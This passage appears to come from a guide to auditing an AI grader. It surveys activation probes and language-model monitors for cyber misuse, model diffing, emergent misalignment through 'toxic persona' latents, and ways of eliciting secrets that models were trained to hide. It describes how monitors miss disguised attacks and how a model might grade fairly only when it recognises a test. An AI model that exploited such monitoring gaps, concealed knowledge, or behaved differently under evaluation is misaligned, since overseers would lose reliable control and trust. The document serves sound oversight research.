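A property with a disputed boundary needs many more examples. For *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained a probe for Reflection AI on over a million labelled chunks of conversation. A language model split each conversation into single requests, actions and explanations, then labelled each chunk by answering a fixed set of questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy. With one label per conversation, a refusal would have counted as harmful because it followed a harmful request.

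The harmless examples need as much care as the harmful ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach among its harmless examples. Without such examples, a probe may learn to detect the subject of cybersecurity instead of requests for help with an attack.

Middle layers are a reasonable place to start. Kramár and colleagues used one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got their best results from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

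Pooling matters more than it may seem. With $x_j$ for the activation at token $j$ and $w$ for the probe's weights, two simple choices are the mean and the maximum:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_{j}\; w \cdot x_j$$

The mean dilutes a short harmful request in a long prompt. The maximum avoids this, but each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token crosses the threshold once in a million times, independently of the others, the chance that at least one token in a 900,000-token prompt does so is

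$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{900{,}000} \approx 0.59$$

Kramár and colleagues found that averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average was a good compromise. Their version also learns how much to weight each token in a window.

Fitting a linear probe is ordinary logistic regression and takes seconds. The results of more complex probes depend on their random starting point, so Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the one that did best on validation data. This typically cut the error by 0.3 percentage points. Switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design cut the error from 6.4% to 2.5%, so a tester should try different designs before retraining the same one.

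To set the threshold, the ministry scores a set of harmless conversations and picks the score that only 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 conversations, the threshold depends on about ten of them, and the standard error of the resulting false-alarm rate is 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Whether a 1% false positive rate is tolerable depends on how rare the property is. If 1,000 of the million conversations ask for help with an attack and the probe catches 90% of them, the ministry gets 900 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

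The final test should use data that differs from the training data in ways the ministry expects to meet in practice. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another. They also tested on prompts of more than 900,000 tokens, although they had trained most of the probes only on short prompts.

### Probes against language-model monitors

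Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with three Gemini models that received instructions for spotting cyberattack requests. The overall error in the table is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack:

| Detector | Overall error | Missed attacks, very long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns | False alarms, harmless security questions |
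|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2.04% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 2.21% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 6.7% |
| **Probe with ten-token windows** | 2.64% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 6.7% |
| **Attention probe, no windows** | 3.53% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 10.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | 3.71% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| **Linear probe, mean of all tokens** | 6.18% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 11.4% |

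In Kramár and colleagues' detailed results, Flash and Pro do slightly better than every probe, although the paper's text says that one probe outperforms all the language models. The uncertainty is large enough that the order of the top few could easily change. The results do show that a good probe has similar accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, while a badly chosen one misses nearly every attack in a long prompt.

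The language models had a clearer advantage on disguised attacks. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe with ten-token windows missed 42.5% of them, while Flash missed 20.7%.

A cascade combines the two. It uses two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, on the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

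When the probe passed 8% of cases to Flash, the two together had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were again wide. One cascade beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

The most recent comparison favours the probe, even over a newer language model that may be a better monitor than Gemini 2.5. Alfano and colleagues built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam and compared it with a monitor based on Kimi K3. They calibrated the detectors to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of benign conversations. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and the monitor caught 72.7%.

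The probe is nonlinear, with about 350,000 parameters and a memory that it updates at every token, so its score can reflect earlier messages. It can also flag a reply partway through, in time to stop it. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply. The attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, although attackers in a replay can't adapt to the probe.

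The 20-point lead probably overstates the probe's advantage in ordinary use. The same labelling procedure produced the training and test labels, so the probe could learn patterns specific to that procedure. The procedure also left chunks unlabelled when it gave no clear answer, which removed borderline cases, where a language model's judgement might help most.

### Do SAE latents make better probes?

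A probe can also take SAE latents as its input. In principle this could help, because a few latents that match real concepts should be easier to learn from than thousands of unlabelled numbers.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested this on AI agents, which are models that can call tools such as a database search. Their probes read the activations just before each step. One predicted whether the step required a tool, and another predicted whether the next tool call was of low, medium or high risk. Raw probes won all eight comparisons on held-out data:

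| Measure | Gemma 3 27B, raw | Gemma 3 27B, SAE | GPT-OSS 20B, raw | GPT-OSS 20B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool needed, accuracy** | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| **Tool needed, macro-F1** | 0.810 | 0.714 | 0.817 | 0.753 |
| **Tool risk, accuracy** | 96.3% | 88.5% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| **Tool risk, macro-F1** | 0.855 | 0.668 | 0.799 | 0.699 |

The accuracy figures for risk are misleadingly high because 876 of the 987 tool calls in the SAE test on GPT-OSS were low-risk. A program that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8%. Macro-F1 is more informative here because it weights the three risk levels equally. Elsewhere in the paper, Tatsat and Shater report even lower macro-F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.64 for the SAE probes.

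They then applied the probes to a different benchmark without retraining them. The raw probes matched the correct answers more often than the SAE probe in three of four comparisons, and less often in the fourth.

Tatsat and Shater recommend SAE features anyway, because someone investigating an alarm can see which latents contributed to it. They work at Barclays, a bank where auditors may ask why a system blocked a transaction. Some of the latents' labels would help an auditor. For risk, the five top latents listed for Gemma were all about passwords, logins or authentication. Other labels would not help, such as "legal and formal language" as a sign that GPT-OSS needs a tool. Switching off ten latents changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer in four of ten cases, which shows that the probe relies on those latents but not that the model does.

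Such explanations can also mislead. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined detectors that flag unusual days in simulated workplace logs. The explanation for the alarms was five latents that were more active on days of misuse. In one analysis, these latents were active on only 14 of 73 new days of misuse, all from two workers. In a larger experiment, removing the selected latents made the model's predictions worse, but no more so on days of misuse than on comparable normal days. An auditor who took the latents' labels as the reason for an alarm could easily have accused someone on weak grounds.

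Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test of accuracy, using 113 datasets with properties ranging from grammatical errors to front-page headlines. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of several kinds of probe and recorded its AUC on test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test AUC fell slightly.

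Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE probes help when data is scarce or poor. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as unequal as 95 to 5, and training sets with up to half the labels wrong. On average, SAE probes brought no improvement in any of these conditions.

They also found that earlier work had probably favoured SAEs because of unequal pooling. When SAE probes could use every token and raw probes only the last one, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets. When the raw probes could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. A fair comparison therefore needs the same pooling for both.

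### AxBench and the reply to it

AxBench tests detection and steering on the same 500 concepts. Its averages over two Gemma 2 models are as follows, with steering scored from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance and fluency combined:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference of means** | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| **Linear probe** | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| **Prompting a language model** | 0.929 | 0.894 |
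| **SAE latent chosen with labelled examples** | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| **Word counts only** | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| **SAE latent chosen by its description** | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Each concept came from the description of an SAE latent, so it had a latent that was supposed to match it. Choosing the latent with labelled examples rather than by its description raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the problem was with the descriptions. But a tester who has labelled examples can train a probe on them, and the probe performed even better.

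A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so the words alone were enough to identify most concepts in these synthetic texts. AxBench provides good evidence about detecting topics but less about detecting properties that depend on context, such as whether a request for a network scan comes from the network's owner.

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it.

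The published reply concerns only steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it used poor descriptions of the latents. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. With tags from several forums, the latents steered the model about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, did in AxBench, but prompting still worked better.

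The comparison somewhat favours SAEs, because the LoRA scores are for AxBench's original concepts, while the tags are simpler and include only those that fit a latent well. Prompting scores rose on the tags too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that this can't explain everything, because the gap between SAEs and prompting also narrowed on how well the text expressed the concept. They make a good case that descriptions matter, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found only a weak link across 90 SAEs between how interpretable an SAE's latents were and how well they steered. Jørgensen and Hansen's reply doesn't change the conclusion about detection, because their method also needs labelled data.

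### What a million conversations cost

Suppose a capable language model monitors conversations of 2,000 tokens each, and needs another 500 tokens of instructions each time. It answers in one word, so the cost of output is negligible. At an assumed API price of $1 per million input tokens, monitoring costs $0.0025 per conversation, or $2,500 per million conversations.

The ministry could instead run its own 27-billion-parameter monitor. At half the H100's peak speed, a million conversations would take

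$$\frac{2 \times (27 \times 10^9) \times 2{,}500 \times 10^6}{5 \times 10^{14}} = 270{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or 75 hours, which costs $206 at the October rental price of $2.74 an hour.

The arithmetic for a linear probe on the ministry's Gemma 2 27B takes less than a tenth of a second for all one million conversations. Encoding every token with the 131,072-latent SAE from the earlier example takes about 80 minutes and costs $4.

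For the up-front costs, we assume an engineer paid $100 an hour takes one day to write and test the monitor's instructions. The raw probe takes three days plus 2,000 training labels at 50 cents each, and the SAE probe takes one day more than that. All the options need the same labelled test set, so we leave its cost out of the table.

| Option | Up-front cost | Cost per million conversations | Total for 1 million | Total for 100 million |
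|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor through an API** | $800 | $2,500 | $3,300 | $251,000 |
| **Monitor on rented chips** | $800 | $206 | $1,000 | $21,000 |
| **Probe on raw activations** | $3,400 | Under $1 | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| **Probe on a downloaded SAE** | $4,200 | $4 | $4,200 | $4,600 |
| **Probe on a newly trained SAE** | $14,200 | $4 | $14,200 | $14,600 |
| **Raw probe, with an API check on 8%** | $4,200 | $200 | $4,400 | $24,000 |

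Applying the break-even formula to the raw probe and the API monitor gives

$$N^* = \frac{3{,}400 - 800}{0.0025 - 0} \approx 1.04 \text{ million conversations}$$

so the ministry's first million conversations bring it almost exactly to the break-even point. Against a monitor on rented chips, the probe needs 12.7 million. Longer transcripts favour the probe. If an agent's transcript has 50,000 tokens, the API monitor costs about 5 cents each time and the probe breaks even after about 51,000 transcripts. The SAE probe never recovers its extra cost compared with the raw probe, because it costs more both before and during use.

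Real systems add overhead that the arithmetic leaves out. Alfano and colleagues measured only a 0.6% drop in Beam's output speed with 64 users at once, but their probe ran on an additional chip. Renting one H100 around the clock costs about $2,000 a month, which is small for a company serving a model of Beam's size but would be the ministry's largest cost. The ministry should therefore run a linear probe on the chips that already serve the model.

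Reviewing false alarms can cost more than any of this. At a rate of 1%, a million conversations produce about 10,000 false alarms. If a person spends two minutes on each at $30 an hour, the review costs $10,000. Halving the false-alarm rate would save more than the probe's entire cost. The best argument for a cascade is that a language model can dismiss many of the false alarms before a person sees them. To get this benefit, the ministry should send high-scoring conversations to the language model as well as uncertain ones.

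### How probes go wrong

A probe may learn a surface cue that happens to correlate with the label. Kantamneni and colleagues found this in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. An ordinary probe had learned the same cue, and it gave its highest scores to punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text.

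A test set from the same source won't reveal this failure, because it contains the same cue. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even an AUC of 0.998 doesn't necessarily mean that a detector has identified malicious content. The ministry can read the passages that score highest in unrelated text, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, and check whether a classifier that only counts words does as well as the probe. It can also write pairs of conversations that use nearly the same words but differ in intent. A probe that gives both conversations in a pair the same score hasn't learned to detect the intent.

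Probes also fail on inputs that differ from their training data. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, one SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the sentences were translated into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not activate on the French phrase. On eight datasets with changes of language, names or style, SAE probes often lost more accuracy than probes on raw activations.

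Changes of format can be just as damaging. One linear probe in Kramár and colleagues' study smoothed its scores over neighbouring tokens and used the highest smoothed score. It missed only 1.7% of attacks in very long prompts but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. In Tatsat and Shater's study, the raw risk probe for GPT-OSS fell from 94.0% accuracy to 52.2% agreement on the new benchmark. The labels may explain some of that drop, since the researchers had to fit the new tools into their old risk levels.

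An overall score can hide this kind of failure if most test inputs are short and in English. The ministry should therefore report missed attacks and false alarms separately by language, length and number of turns. After launch, it won't have labels for most conversations, but a sudden change in the share of flagged conversations in one group is a reason to label a sample from that group.

Training on long prompts can fix the length problem, but Kramár and colleagues found that it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. That may still be practical for a linear probe. Their window-based probes did nearly as well without long-prompt training.

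Updating a model can change a probe's false-alarm rate in a way that standard accuracy measures such as AUC can miss. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while they replaced the underlying models with updated versions. They had set each threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 10 of 18 comparisons the rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 comparisons.

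AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if they all move together. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the threshold is set so that 1% of them exceed it. The threshold then lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, that distance shrinks to 1.03 and 15% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold, but the AUC stays the same.

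To detect this, the ministry should keep the harmless conversations it used to set the threshold, run them through each new version and count how many the probe flags. If the count has changed, it can choose a new threshold from the new scores without labelling anything. In nine of Shire and Kim's comparisons, resetting the threshold this way brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

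A new threshold isn't enough if the order of the scores has changed too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studied this problem in two open-weight models. According to Shire and Kim, it found that fine-tuning often made an old probe stale by measures based on AUC. It also tested a remedy, learning a map between the old and new models' activations on the same unlabelled texts, which repaired all 111 stale cases in the main test. But Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false-alarm rate wrong at the old threshold, so the ministry would still have to set a new one.

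Refitting the probe is simpler if the ministry has kept its labelled conversations. It can run the recorded text through the new model, even though an older model wrote the replies. For 4,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, this takes about 14 minutes on an H100 and costs 66 cents.

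## Compare two models or two versions of one

If the supplier of the ministry's grader releases a new version, the ministry can compare it with the old one and focus on what changed, which is easier than auditing the new version from scratch. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" programs that show software developers which lines of code have changed.

For most replacements, the ministry should start by having a language model compare the two versions' replies. This finds about as much as an SAE does and works on closed models. If the new version is a fine-tuned copy of the old one and the ministry has both sets of weights, it can then compare their output probabilities on ordinary text, which takes little compute.

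| Access to both models | What to compare | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| **Replies** | The text, using a language model or another model's SAE | The difference has to appear in the replies |
| **Output probabilities** | The scores of every possible next token | Usually needs a shared vocabulary |
| **Activations** | Average activations, or the activity of SAE latents | Works best if one model is a version of the other |
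| **Weights** | The matrices themselves | Both models need the same architecture |
| **Activations, plus training** | Latents of a joint dictionary | Many candidates to check |

### Two ways to compare replies

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of models by sending 1,000 real user prompts to both models in each pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both replies to each prompt and lists the differences. Software then groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The method keeps a group only if one model accounts for at least 65% of the differences in it.

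*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare two models using an SAE without access to the internals of either. An open "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the text that the two models wrote, and the reader's SAE shows which latents are active in each reply. If a latent for hedging is active in 30% of one model's replies and 10% of the other's, hedging is a candidate difference between them. One reader can process text from any number of models.

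Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on three pairs:

| Comparison | Language model found | Reader's SAE found |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice** | Harmful advice, false statements, much shorter replies | Harmful advice, aggressive business strategies |
| **Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | More tables and headings, less narrative | More table symbols, headings and mathematical notation |
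| **Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume the user is a woman** | Shorter, repetitive replies, false statements | Shorter, repetitive replies |

Both methods found real, previously undocumented changes in Gemini. For example, the share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The SAE method tended to describe symbols and wording, while the language model described behaviour. Only the language model reported that Qwen's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

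Jiang and colleagues had reached a more favourable verdict on SAEs, which found larger differences than their language-model baselines did. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. Let $f$ be the share of reply pairs in which a judge sees the behaviour, and $a$ the share of those in which it points to the right model. A score like the one Jiang and colleagues used is then

$$f\,(2a - 1)$$

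A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore report $f$ and $a$ separately. They also improved the language-model method.

Kempf and colleagues give no costs, but Jiang and colleagues found that the language-model approach used two to eight times as many tokens. The difference in cost is small for a single comparison. At the assumed $1 per million input tokens, having the language model read 1,000 pairs of replies costs about $2.50. Running the reader over the same text costs about 50 cents for 12 minutes of H100 time, plus the cost of relabelling some latents. With either method, testing 40 hypotheses on 500 new pairs adds about $5. The reader saves more as the number of models grows, because it processes each model's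 replies only once. The language model would have to read the replies again for each pair, and ten models form 45 pairs.

### Choose prompts that could reveal the change

Neither method detected that the third model assumed its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption. Even on those, the judges saw it in fewer than 7% of replies, with no significant difference between the two versions, so a better way of summarising the replies would not have helped.

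An agent that writes its own prompts can search more widely. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that sends prompts to both models for up to ten rounds, with up to five samples per prompt. The agent is instructed to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. It found, for example, that Gemini 3 Flash often named the hero "Elias Thorne" in short stories about brave professionals, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names.

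The researchers also gave one copy of a model secret instructions that applied only to certain prompts, such as replying in French to prompts under 30 words. The agent often identified what had changed, but was worse at identifying when the change applied. For subtle changes, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four, it almost always did better than an agent that could see only one model.

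This agent also missed the assumption about the user's gender. Google DeepMind blames the test model, because the extra training had also made its replies shorter and plainer, which was easier to see. That is a fair defence, but a real update can have obvious side effects too. The ministry should therefore include prompts on subjects where a hidden change would matter, such as policies that differ only in the endorser's country.

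The method should also be run on two sets of replies from the old version. These differ only by chance, so any difference the method finds is a false alarm. Google DeepMind's agent had a low false-alarm rate when it compared identical models.

### Fine-tuning can leave traces in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a case where a cheap white-box comparison clearly beat prompting. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in its activations at each of the first five tokens:

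$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{new}} - h_j^{\text{old}}\big)$$

They then translated $\bar{\delta}_j$ into likely tokens and used it as a steering vector. One version of Qwen had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Steering it with $\bar{\delta}_j$ made it write about cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

Using these results and five questions to each pair of models, an agent based on GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to activations identified it for 39%. The second agent could send only ordinary prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how well prefilling or scaffolded tools would have done.

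The method works because the fine-tuning was narrow. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its training error by leaning towards cakes even in text about something else. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. This is another way implanted behaviours can make a method look better than it would be on a real update.

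A comparison of output probabilities copes better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the old model's logit for each token $v$ from the new model's at every position $x$ in ordinary text:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

One method is to find the 100 tokens whose log-probability increases most between the two models at each position, then count how often each token makes this list. The count can reveal changes that sampling would miss. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a billion to one in ten million, the word will still almost never appear in replies, but its log-probability will have risen by 4.6.

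Diff Mining beat the activation method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. It counts as a black-box method, but few commercial interfaces return the logits of every token, so in practice the ministry would need both sets of weights. With the default settings of 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each, comparing two versions of Gemma 2 27B would take about seven seconds of H100 time.

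Kocher and colleagues also tried it on an open copy of the model with 52 invented beliefs about reward models, from the auditing game described earlier. The top tokens, which included "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", related to at least a third of the beliefs. Such a list is a good start, but some tokens make sense only to someone who already knows the beliefs. For instance, "math" matched the belief that reward models prefer replies reassuring the user that maths can be difficult. The choice of text matters too, since words for colours appeared only when the text was Spanish or multilingual.

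Kempf and colleagues also compared probabilities, but with less success. They looked for the points in a reply where two Gemini releases' next-token probabilities differed most, then had both models continue from there. This mostly revealed differences in formatting.

### Weights against probabilities

Two versions with the same architecture have matrices of the same size, so the tester can subtract one set of weights from the other. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the difference into simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

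$$W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to activations along one direction, $v_i$, and adds something along another, $u_i$. The number $\sigma_i$ gives its strength.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, keeps only the largest part for each matrix in order to isolate what fine-tuning added. It compares this with adversarial decoding, a black-box method that amplifies the difference between the two models' logits as the model writes. The basic idea is to sample from

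$$\ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Tokens that fine-tuning made slightly more likely then become likely enough to appear. Kocher and colleagues point out a weakness of such amplification, which is that the strength needed to reveal a very unlikely token may also make the text incoherent.

The study tested both methods on the 56 AuditBench models. The weight method did much better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but barely improved on the baseline for models trained on transcripts. Adversarial decoding matched the weight method's performance, and also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the original model. A tester with full logits therefore has little reason to seek access to the weights just to find out what changed.

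Weight differences may be more useful for monitoring. *Watch the Weights* (2025) measures how closely each activation lines up with the main directions of the weight difference. A close match suggests the input is triggering something the model learned in fine-tuning. The ministry could use this measure to flag unusual inputs without labelled examples.

### Train one dictionary on both models

If the ministry switches to a model from another company, it can't subtract weights or activations, because the two models store information differently. A crosscoder gets round this by learning one set of latents for both. Each latent $i$ has a direction $d_i^A$ in model A and $d_i^B$ in model B, and their lengths show which model uses it more:

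$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 1 suggests the latent belongs only to A, and 0.5 suggests the two models share it. Training favours shared latents because they help reconstruct both models' activations, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some latents for each model. The Chinese Communist Party latent in Qwen and the American exceptionalism latent in Llama came from a crosscoder of this kind. It was trained on 100 million pairs of activations, which takes only a few H100-hours by the earlier arithmetic. An ordinary crosscoder found one weaker version of the Qwen latent and missed the Llama one.

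On artificial data with known answers, reserving latents found more of the real differences but usually raised more false alarms. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) says that a comparison can produce thousands of latents exclusive to one model, of which perhaps only a small fraction matter. However, the Party latent reappeared in all five repetitions, and the American one in four.

Even a latent that looks exclusive to one model may only look that way because of how the dictionary was trained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which an apparent difference between shared and exclusive latents appeared with one dictionary size but not another. Steering is a useful check. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened a copyright latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the model refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, which is good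 evidence that the latent controls refusals.

An organisation that compares many models can reuse the dictionary. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one on four models and connected a fifth by fitting a single linear map. They then trained a small SAE on what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. In all six runs, three on each of two models with planted behaviours, the small SAE's top latent matched the planted behaviour. A new SAE and a new crosscoder both failed on the one model where the researchers tried them. The planted behaviours were again narrow, so a real difference between two companies' models may be much harder to find.

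### OpenAI's persona latents: the best case for SAEs

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or wrong advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user needed money quickly, the version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance told them to rob a bank.

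The researchers looked for the cause with an SAE that they had trained on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts and recorded the average activity of all 2.1 million latents.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activity had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment. Suppressing these ten reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
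4. They read the passages on which the ten were most active.

The strongest latent was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several other latents were related to sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate morally questionable characters from its original training text, and that the bad examples strengthened this tendency because such a character would give bad advice.

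Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found a similar pattern in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

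Prompting alone would have shown much of this. The 44 prompts revealed the misalignment, and comparing fine-tuned models showed which training data caused it. Prompting might even have suggested the explanation, because when OpenAI rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, the model's chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". But GPT-4o doesn't write out such reasoning, and a mention of a persona doesn't prove that the persona causes the behaviour, whereas the steering experiments provided evidence that it does.

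The SAE also detected the problem earlier. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared once the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But testing with more prompts or more varied ones might have detected it sooner. The researchers had picked the latent by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so the result shows that an SAE can detect a known problem early, which is easier than discovering a new one.

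Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy because the behaviour was already known, simple to provoke and the result of brief fine-tuning. They partly tested the harder case by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Somebody would have had to recognise that these latents mattered, but reading 100 labels is manageable.

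An SAE trained before the fine-tuning worked here because the fine-tuning strengthened something the model already had. A downloaded SAE could work the same way if the ministry fine-tunes its own grader and the grader starts giving reckless advice.

The ministry could also repair the model without finding the cause. In OpenAI's experiment, further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

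## Read what the model knows but does not say

People most often recommend white-box methods when the information that matters doesn't show in the model's words, as with the early warning from OpenAI's toxic persona latent. The ministry's grader might guess which party an applicant belongs to and use the guess without mentioning it. It might also recognise when the ministry is testing it for fairness, and grade more fairly then than in ordinary use.

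The argument for using white-box methods is that a model has to represent a fact to act on it, so its activations should reveal the fact even if the model denies knowing it. But in the main comparison on known secrets, prefilling did better than any white-box method. NLAs have produced some evidence that models can be aware of being tested without saying so, but this evidence is very hard to check.

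### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One group of models gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another model follows a hidden instruction, such as to reply in Polish, that is encoded in Base64 and sent with the user's question. Some models in the last group give advice suited to a woman and others give advice suited to a man, although the user has not mentioned their gender.

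A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It saw the model's reply to a demand for the secret, plus the output of one method. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction, where the score measures how close the best guess came in meaning. The scores are out of 100:

| Information for the auditor | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
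| **Reply only** | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| **Logit lens** | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| **Tokens most similar to the activation** | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| **Descriptions of active SAE latents** | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| **Prefilled reply** | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| **Prefilled user message** | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The prefilled replies began with words like "My secret is:", and the prefilled user messages began with words like "Yes, it's:". The best black-box method beat the best white-box method by about 45 points on the instruction and 11 on gender. On the secret word, where every method mostly failed, it led by only 3 points.

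White-box methods did badly here partly because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so the activations may not contain it. They did much better on ordinary requests for a hint. The auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the hint alone and about 85% of the time with the logit lens or the tokens linked to SAE latents. Cywiński and colleagues did not try prefilling on these requests. A tester should run white-box tools on prompts that the model can answer well only by using the secret. But a tester who can ask for several hints may not need any tool, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary conversation might reveal these secrets.

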